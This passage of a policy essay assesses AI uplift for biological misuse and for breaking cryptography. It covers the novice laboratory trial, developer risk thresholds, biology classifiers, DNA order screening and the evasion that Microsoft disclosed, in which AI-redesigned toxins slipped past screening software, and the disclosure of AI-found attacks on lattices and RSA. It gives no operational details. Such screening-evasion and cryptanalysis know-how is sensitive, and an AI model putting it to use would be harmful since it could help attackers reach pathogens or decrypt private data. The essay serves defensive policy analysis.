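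4. **Longer-term response.** Officials ask the developer to limit the tool to people at recognised institutions with a reasonable purpose. DNA suppliers develop better screening. Designs might also carry a signed certificate recording what the user asked for, so that a supplier can check for harmful intent. Meanwhile, health agencies explore using the tool to design vaccines and antibodies.

The proposal's cyber scenario ends after a year, when an adversary attacks and achieves almost nothing. In the biological scenario, which has no such ending, officials keep monitoring the tool and gradually build defences. Most of these would take far longer than 6 to 12 months to complete.

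The developer also has less to do here than in the cyber case. Its main task is to restrict access, but that may not be possible because the proposal's summary describes the tool as open-source. To restrict access, the developer would have to withhold the new version.

### A trial with 153 novices

The urgency of these countermeasures depends on how much models help people misuse biology. Most tests measure how well a model answers biology questions, which doesn't show whether a person could use the answers in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly.

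The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. Everyone first had four hours of training in using such models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone and without instructions on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The study used a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

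| Result | With language models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row, the main measure, shows no benefit from the models. Only nine people in the whole study completed the three core tasks. The difference in the second row could be chance. The difference in the third row is statistically significant, but it leaves out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of all participants.

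Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models got at least a little further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone. Over the weeks, participants with access to models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without access became more confident that models would have helped them. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

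The trial can't rule out an effect that would matter. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. With so few finishing in either group, a rise from 6.6% to about 12% would have had only a 36% chance of showing up as statistically significant. The trial also left out acquiring the materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. On the other hand, an attacker might have more than eight weeks, more practice with the models, and a 2026 model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. (The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the work and had a representative on its advisory board, but no authority over the design.)

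### What developers report about newer models

The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, whom the newest models may help most. Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon of either kind.

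Anthropic treated Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 finding a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. The two verdicts may not be directly comparable, because Anthropic updated its threshold for novel weapons in August (*Risk Report*, 2026).

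In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to work on problems with the model's help. One problem involved viruses that infect only bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still rated its ideas as more original than they were.

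Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have changed it. He also doubts that this kind of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, raises the related problem that Anthropic depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR could identify dated from May. Anthropic released three Mythos models between June and November, so slow tests could easily fall behind.

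In July 2025, OpenAI began treating some of its models as "High" risk in biology as a precaution, because it had no definitive proof that they could help a novice cause severe harm but couldn't rule it out. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave the model its top rating, "Critical", for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

A developer that waits for proof from a laboratory trial will get it late. The novice trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared six months later, by which time developers had replaced the models it tested. It therefore makes sense for developers to impose safeguards based on quicker but less reliable tests, provided they relax those safeguards if better evidence supports doing so.

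### Blocking almost all of biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost every biology question blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could outperform experts on some complex tasks, and that useful requests often resemble harmful ones. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. A careful attacker can disguise a dangerous request as either kind of work.

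Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 and make its biology classifier more precise afterwards, rather than delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. It accepted that this would frustrate people who asked about biology. On 7 August it introduced a version of the classifier with rewritten rules, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Patients could then ask Fable 5 about their test results, and doctors could get more help with clinical questions. Help Net Security reports that biology blocks fell by about another 40% with Fable 5.2 in November. If those two figures measure the same thing, Fable now blocks biology requests roughly a tenth as often as it did at launch.

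Professional researchers gained much less. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so Anthropic said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered laboratories special subscriptions but limited their biologists and chemists to the Opus models.

Anthropic's solution is the Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. It gives vetted professionals Mythos with looser biology safeguards but keeps the other safeguards. Anthropic had enrolled a few participants by August. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* still described wider enrolment as coming soon, and only American organisations had Mythos 5.1. By November, organisations could apply. Most biologists, including some who work on vaccines, therefore waited at least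 three months for a way to get access to the strongest model.

The broad block was still a reasonable way to start. Researchers could still use Opus 5, a capable model, and answering a biology question that should have been refused could contribute to irreversible harm. But Anthropic knew before the launch that the block would shut out legitimate biologists, and it could have had the verification programme ready by then.

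### A separate model for life scientists

OpenAI released a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, in April 2026. It helps with tasks such as reviewing research, analysing genetic data and planning experiments. In a test with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, OpenAI compared its predictions about unpublished RNA sequences with 57 past scores from human experts. The best of ten attempts beat more than 95% of the experts' scores. (Choosing the best of ten flatters the model, since a user doesn't always know which attempt is best.)

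At first, only qualified business customers in the United States could get GPT-Rosalind. Early customers included Amgen and Moderna. Since 11 September, eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply. They must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules to prevent misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure setting. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that buying a subscription doesn't give access on its own.

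A separate model is easier to control than a general one because OpenAI can withhold it from nearly everyone without inconveniencing people who use its general models for unrelated work. The general models still contain the biological knowledge, however, so they need their own safeguards.

Cases from September illustrate another limit of vetting. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic found scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biology. Anthropic described five cases, banned the accounts and shared its findings with the government and other AI companies. The work could have supported weapons development, but that doesn't prove anyone intended it to.

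Checking names and university posts might not have excluded these users, so life-science programmes need usage records as much as cyber programmes do. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, adds that Anthropic acted voluntarily. A company that ignored the same activity might not have broken any law.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Safeguards on one model don't help if an attacker uses another, so defenders need a control that works whichever model produced the design. The best place for one is the purchase of DNA, which scientists commonly order from specialist companies that make whatever sequence the customer sends. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Horvitz and colleagues, calls this step a "key choke point" because it is where a digital design becomes physical.

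Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes DNA order screening from a supplier's point of view. The company compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many suppliers follow a common procedure through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

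The system has three main weaknesses:

- **Screening is voluntary for many suppliers.** It costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the customer. Gammack wants the government to make it compulsory for this reason.
- **Some laboratories don't need a supplier.** AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) points to benchtop machines that let users make their own material. Manufacturers can check who buys the machines, but they have less control over what a buyer does next.
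- **Databases contain known threats.** A design that looks unlike anything in the database may get through.

### The weakness that Microsoft found

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, tested the last of these weaknesses. In Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, Horvitz explains that AI protein-design tools could redesign toxic proteins to get past screening software while keeping their structure and possibly their function. In WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, he compares the method to paraphrasing, since a plagiarism checker that looks for copied sentences can miss an essay that makes the same points in different words.

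Thousands of redesigned protein variants passed through screening software undetected, according to Microsoft's summary of *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). Before announcing this, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues worked with the makers of the software, who updated their databases and adjusted their programs, and the fix went to DNA suppliers around the world.

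GlobalSpec reports that the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The summary gives the earlier result as a number of variants, not a percentage, so it is unclear exactly how much the software improved. The sequences were also computer predictions, and it is unclear how the proteins would behave in reality, so some of the 3% that the software missed might be harmless.

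A 3% miss rate is less worrying in DNA screening than in a chatbot's classifier. Someone whose jailbreak fails can try again within seconds, while a customer whose DNA order is flagged may have to explain it to the supplier's staff, and every further attempt adds to the evidence. But the updated software protects people only if suppliers install it and follow up on its warnings.

The first technical report on the problem is dated 27 October 2023, according to the publication list in Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project*. The *Science* paper appeared about 23 months later, on 2 October 2025. Ordinary scientific review took up part of that time, but the total was still nearly eight times the 90 days that software researchers usually allow before disclosing a flaw. The delay seems justified, because many companies had to prepare the repair and attackers had no obvious need for earlier publication.

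Even then, the team didn't publish the sensitive data and methods. It placed them with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an independent organisation that sorts the material by hazard and reviews each request for access. Applicants must say who they are and why they need the material. Other researchers can therefore check the work and build on it, while the public paper explains the weakness without supplying the means to exploit it.

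This is the closest biological equivalent so far to the software response. It worked because the flaw was in the screening programs, which Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues could repair, unlike people's vulnerability to the toxins.

### What developers build and fund

AI companies have mostly contributed research tools to longer-term defences. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to chosen targets, an early step in making many medicines, and outside laboratories tested the results. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. One target came from Nipah virus, which kills a large share of the people it infects. Anthropic says the model's best design for that target bound ten times as strongly as the best entries in an earlier competition, but notes in a footnote that an entry aimed at a different part of the same protein did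 about as well.

Before a protein that binds to a virus in the laboratory can become a treatment, researchers have to find out whether it is safe, whether it works in patients and whether anyone can manufacture enough of it. OpenAI expects GPT-Rosalind to speed up the early stages of drug discovery. That could help a great deal over a decade, but it wouldn't shorten a clinical trial that takes years.

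The sums are small for the size of the task. Anthropic's AI for Science programme offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, but it supports science in general, not biodefence specifically. In 2025 OpenAI invested in two start-ups. It led a $15 million round in Red Queen Bio, which develops defences against AI-enabled biological threats, and joined a $30 million round in Valthos, which builds software to detect threats and update treatments. Other investors supplied part of both sums. By comparison, Anthropic's fund for open-source software security is worth $35 million in credits, and a single late-stage vaccine trial can cost more than all of these together.

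Protective equipment gets less attention from AI companies, but it has an important advantage over vaccines. A good respirator works against a new virus as well as an old one, so a government can buy it before anyone knows what the threat will be. Cleaner indoor air has the same advantage. Both depend more on factories, storage and money than on better AI models, and a developer could help pay for them.

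Detection also deserves more funding. If a laboratory notices an unfamiliar virus in wastewater or hospital samples a few weeks earlier, health authorities have more time to isolate patients and start work on a vaccine. Early detection helps with natural outbreaks too, so the spending wouldn't be wasted if no attack ever came.

### What only governments can do

A developer can encourage DNA suppliers to screen orders but can't force them to. A new US screening policy covers only federally funded science, so a customer with private money can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend the policy.

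Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would close much of this gap. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the Commerce Department would have to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, would get a place to test screening tools, so the rules could change as design tools improve. The rules need that flexibility because a law that only required checks for known sequences would have missed the variants Microsoft found. Gammack supports the bill and prefers a national rule to separate state ones, though California is considering its own.

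Governments also have to do the work that AI companies can't do safely or profitably. They can test a suspected pathogen in a secure laboratory, as in the 2024 scenario, and they decide when a vaccine is safe enough to use. They can promise to buy treatments for a disease before anyone has caught it, which ordinary customers won't do. They also hold the intelligence that Hersman's proposed threat centre would combine with what developers know.

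No government can make every foreign supplier screen its orders. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests requiring foreign companies to meet American screening rules if they want to sell in the United States. Hopkins also recommends adding screening requirements to federal purchasing and aligning them with international standards. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have started their own efforts. A market-access requirement could get foreign suppliers to screen orders sooner than a treaty would, but it wouldn't affect companies that don't sell to Americans.

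## Disclosing AI-found attacks on cryptography

A new attack on encryption can consist of a few pages of mathematics. Once other people know it, they can use it without the model that found it, so withdrawing the model or tightening its classifiers won't stop them. The attack is also easier to steal than the model. A cap on outgoing data slows the theft of a terabyte of weights, but not of a file small enough to email. The countermeasure is to replace the weak encryption wherever people use it, which takes years.

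It can also be hard to recognise dangerous mathematics in advance. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports that researchers have since used that work to attack some encryption schemes. These attacks are a small step, because the computation they need still grows almost exponentially with the size of the problem. However, they came from a result that wasn't about encryption.

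### Public keys, RSA and lattices

Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate privately without first meeting to agree on a secret. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message to them, and a private key, which only they can use to unlock it. Similar mathematics produces digital signatures, which show that a website or a software update is genuine.

These schemes rely on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA, one of the oldest, uses the product of two large prime numbers. A computer can multiply the primes almost instantly, but it can't feasibly work them out from the product if they are large enough (Gongora, *Digital security*). Finding the primes would take many trillions of years for the common 2048-bit version of RSA, according to Metz in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. Elliptic-curve cryptography,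 also widely used, relies on a different hard problem and needs shorter keys.

The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve such problems quickly. Nobody has built one, but cryptographers have prepared replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Many of these use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is hard without a convenient description of the grid, which serves as the private key. Structured lattices have a repeating pattern, so a short key can describe a large grid, but an attacker may be able to exploit the pattern.

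Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* describes the three post-quantum standards that NIST, the US standards agency, published in August 2024. ML-KEM, which sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures, both use structured lattices. SLH-DSA also produces signatures but uses hash functions.

### What Anthropic found

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices. An internal Claude model had found the results, and AI models had written proofs that a computer could check. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger.

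An attack like this can still be useless at the sizes people use. Suppose, with invented formulas, that an old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³), where n is the size of the problem:

| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 steps | 2^512 steps |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 steps | 2^1,000 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 steps | 2^1,728 steps |

The new attack is far better at the largest size but far worse at the smallest, and Anthropic's algorithm has the same limitation. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, says that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall well short of breaking the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The stronger versions are also out of reach of Anthropic's algorithm, because they use more blocks of the same size and it gains its advantage when the blocks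 grow.

Anthropic found no better attack that ordinary computers could run on mainstream lattice schemes, and its other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. But it said it now had less long-term confidence in structured lattices. That seems right, since people often improve an attack after it is first published.

### Two weeks of private review

Anthropic showed the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication. It also gave drafts to the US government. It had followed a similar procedure for HAWK, an experimental signature scheme that Claude Mythos Preview had helped attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says the company told HAWK's designers in June and published in July, with a notice on NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers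 Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. Withdrawing it was easy because HAWK was still a candidate standard. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are already in use, so no small group of designers could withdraw them.

A false alarm from 2024 shows why review is useful. TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* (2024) recounts how the researcher Yilei Chen published what looked like a fast quantum attack on lattices, and other experts needed eight days to find the error. Computer-checked proofs largely remove this risk, but experts still have to decide whether the theorem describes a real system. Cryptography Engineering's *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* makes this point about Anthropic's July work, which included a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher. Claude developed the attack in about a week, and two researchers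 then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct.

The November review leaked. Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on the main paper, posted a hash of its title, like the hashes in Anthropic's ledger of software flaws. Anyone could test guesses against the hash, and by the next morning someone had recovered the title, according to the timeline in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Meanwhile, an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the website of a new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), and Elon Musk repeated a rumour that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA.

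Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, publicly reassured owners of cryptocurrency. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that he later asked why Anthropic had left that to "random folks like me". He has a point, because Anthropic could have said, without helping an attacker, that the coming papers didn't threaten any system in use. But if a company always denies harmless rumours, people can infer from its silence that a rumour is dangerous. It needs a standard reply to both kinds, such as a date by which outside reviewers will report.

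CIRG, a panel of 21 members serving in a personal capacity, published its assessment on the same evening as the papers. It concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the NIST standards, and that delaying the switch to them would leave people dependent on older schemes that are much easier for a quantum computer to break. It also expects others to refine the attack soon.

The panel is a good start, but Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) notes that the panel's website doesn't explain how it will choose cases or whether it has any formal authority. Its members also have professional interests in the schemes they assess. The employer of one member, Lyubashevsky, helped develop both standards. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached the same conclusion as the panel, and the papers are now public for anyone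 to check. After reviewing the research, NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. It also promised a faster timetable for retiring the older schemes but gave no dates.

### Old RSA keys, and discoveries nobody has published

Earlier in November, Google DeepMind had announced two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys. One affects a protection on digital signatures. The other reduces the average effort of breaking each further key about 30-fold when many are attacked together, according to the Russian-language article *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026). Google's AI agents worked with researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and the French institute Inria, and the work was tested in an isolated environment. Neither weakness threatens keys of 2048 bits or more.

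Google had an easier decision than Anthropic because the replacement for 1024-bit keys already exists and most important systems use it. Publication gives the remaining users a reason to change. It also exposes anyone who can't, such as the owner of an old device with a fixed key, but those keys were already close to being breakable. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that in September an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge in about ten days with thousands of chips.

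In a different and potentially more serious case, the NSA said on 2 December that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The Financial Times named the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. Nobody has published the details.

| | Anthropic's lattice papers | Google DeepMind's RSA work | The unpublished discoveries |
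|---|---|---|---|
| What they affect | Some of the mathematics behind the new standards | Old 1024-bit RSA keys | "Some" systems in use, which officials haven't named |
| Quantum computer needed | Yes, an unrealistically large one | No | Not disclosed |
| Danger now | None at real key sizes | Limited to systems with outdated keys | No "immediate and widespread threat", officials say |
| Who knew first | Outside cryptographers and the US government | Academic partners | The US government and some companies |
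| Public details | Full papers | A description of both weaknesses | None |

The NSA called the threat "significant" on the same day that it and two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* reconciles the two statements by pointing out that attackers can store data now and decrypt it later. This explanation is plausible, but only people who have seen the discoveries can confirm it.

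### Whether to publish

A developer with a dangerous result can publish it, tell only governments, or wait. Publishing the lattice papers was the right choice because nobody can use the attack, and the people who design and choose encryption need the details. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne argued in The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* that there was little reason to keep the results secret for so long. Two weeks seems a reasonable time to work out the consequences of four difficult papers, though a harmless result doesn't need much longer.

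The decision is harder when an attack would work on systems in use. The usual deadline of 30 or 90 days for disclosing software flaws would expire long before people had replaced their encryption. But a developer can't count on keeping the attack secret until the replacement is finished. If there is a 2% chance each month that somebody else finds the same attack, the chance of rediscovery is about 38% over two years and 89% over nine. The attack might therefore stay secret through an emergency replacement, but probably not through one that lasts until 2035.

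AI may also speed up rediscovery. Coinlive reports a company founder's claim that two students with AI agents reproduced about 80% of an undisclosed Google advance in quantum attacks over a weekend. The founder was promoting his own team, so the figure deserves caution. Even a vague warning helps others search, because they then know there is something to find. Within two days of the NSA's statement, several cryptographers had named P-256, a common elliptic curve, as a likely target. They may be wrong. Mozilla is moving away from the curve but says it has no inside information.

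Stored data also complicates the timing. Suppose a hospital sends a record that must stay private for 20 years, and attackers keep a copy whose encryption they can break ten years from now. Replacing the encryption next year would protect records sent after that, but not this one. Every month without a warning adds to what attackers can eventually read. But publishing the method would let anyone with stored data read it as soon as they could run the attack. It therefore makes sense to warn people early and withhold the method, which is roughly what happened on 2 December.

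If a warning comes without evidence, people have to take it largely on trust. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said that he had been briefed and that people shouldn't underestimate the problem, but added that "we're not doomed". A security expert in The Journal's *'No need to panic' (just yet) over unusual warning from AI companies* (2026) called his first message immature and ill-prepared. Alarm can also lead people to do nothing. Homeland Security News Wire's *Anthropic’s Infeasible Attack Is No Reason to Delay Quantum-Resistant Encryption* warns that executives who read that the new encryption has been "cracked" may postpone paying for it. The developer would ease some of the mistrust by letting independent cryptographers see the result and say publicly how urgent it is.

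Telling only a government limits how many people know about the attack, but governments also benefit from breaking encryption. The NSA protects American systems and spies on foreign ones. The press reported in 2013 that it had got around much of the encryption used online, although experts concluded that it had used workarounds and hadn't broken the mathematics, according to MIT Technology Review's *NSA Leak Leaves Crypto-Math Intact but Highlights Known Workarounds* (2013). An agency that receives a working attack may want to use it before anyone fixes the weakness.

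A secret weakness may not stay with the agency that knows about it. Cryptography Engineering's *On the Juniper backdoor* describes network devices that appear to have contained a deliberate weakness derived from an NSA design. In 2012 an unknown party altered it and could then eavesdrop on the devices' users. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă* reports that some mathematicians now suspect AI companies of hiding attacks or selling them to governments. The mathematicians offer no direct evidence, and the NSA's public warning counts against the idea that the agency simply kept these discoveries for itself. But the incident-reporting laws don't clearly cover a mathematical result that nobody has misused, so the public depends on the companies and the agency to disclose such results.

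A company could also stop using its models to look for attacks on encryption. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff to do this because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Stopping temporarily is sensible if the company can't store such a result securely, but stopping permanently would leave the discovery to someone else, who might not warn anybody.

### Replacing the world's encryption

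Governments had set deadlines for the switch before the December warnings, and these still stand until NIST announces its new dates:

| Date | US federal systems | British recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | – | Find the encryption that needs replacing and make a plan |
| End of 2030 | New key-establishment methods on the most important systems | Finish the highest-priority work |
| End of 2031 | New signatures on the same systems | – |
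| 2035 | Remaining systems, depending on risk and available products | All systems |

Some companies are moving faster. Cloudflare has moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 and hopes to finish most critical systems by the end of March. From 15 March, Google's Chrome browser will show a full-page warning on sites whose certificates depend on P-256. Just over half of certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key, so many website owners have a few months to switch.

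Encryption of web traffic is the most advanced part of the switch to post-quantum cryptography. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (October 2025) reported that most human visits through its network already used post-quantum encryption. Signatures are further behind. Engineers had reason to leave them until later, since an attacker can store an encrypted message and read it in ten years but can't go back and forge a signature on today's payment. Leaving signatures until later becomes riskier if AI might suddenly find an attack that works on ordinary computers, because forgery could then begin at once.

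The new schemes use more data. Setting up a key with a common version of ML-KEM takes 2,272 bytes of communication, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve method (Patton and Schwabe, 2025, *Prepping for post-quantum*). The smallest ML-DSA signature listed by Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, takes 2,420 bytes, while a comparable RSA signature takes 384. The difference barely matters on a laptop, but it may be a serious problem for satellite navigation or cars that exchange short radio messages.

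Coordination probably takes longer than the engineering. A government can issue a digital driving licence with a new signature, but this achieves little until shops and airports can verify it. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* adds that many applications and devices include their own encryption code, which organisations have to update one by one. The Straits Times' *'Don't panic'* reports that nobody raised a hand when a speaker at an expert meeting in Amsterdam on 3 December asked whose organisation had an emergency plan in case AI broke RSA or elliptic curves. A consultant at the meeting put the cost of the switch at 2.5% to 5% of one year's IT budget, spread over several years, which most large organisations can afford.

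Since the replacements may also fail, CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes that rely on different mathematics so that an attacker must break both. If each scheme had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. The panel also wants engineers to be able to change one scheme without rebuilding the rest of the system, and it wants more standards with different designs. SLH-DSA can already replace ML-DSA for signatures, but it can't set up shared keys.

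AI developers can help choose those designs by attacking them first. Chris Peikert, a member of CIRG, wants companies to give academic cryptographers their strongest models and enough computing time, and to publish failed attacks. A failed attack is useful evidence only if the company also reports how much effort went into it. If a model breaks one scheme in a week and makes no progress on another in six months, NIST has more reason to prefer the second.

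Developers could also use their models to find old encryption in software, much as they already use them to find flaws. This would help organisations make the inventories they need before they can replace anything, and it wouldn't require anyone to reveal a secret attack. It would be less useful for a device whose maker has closed or no longer issues updates, because the owner may have to buy a new one.
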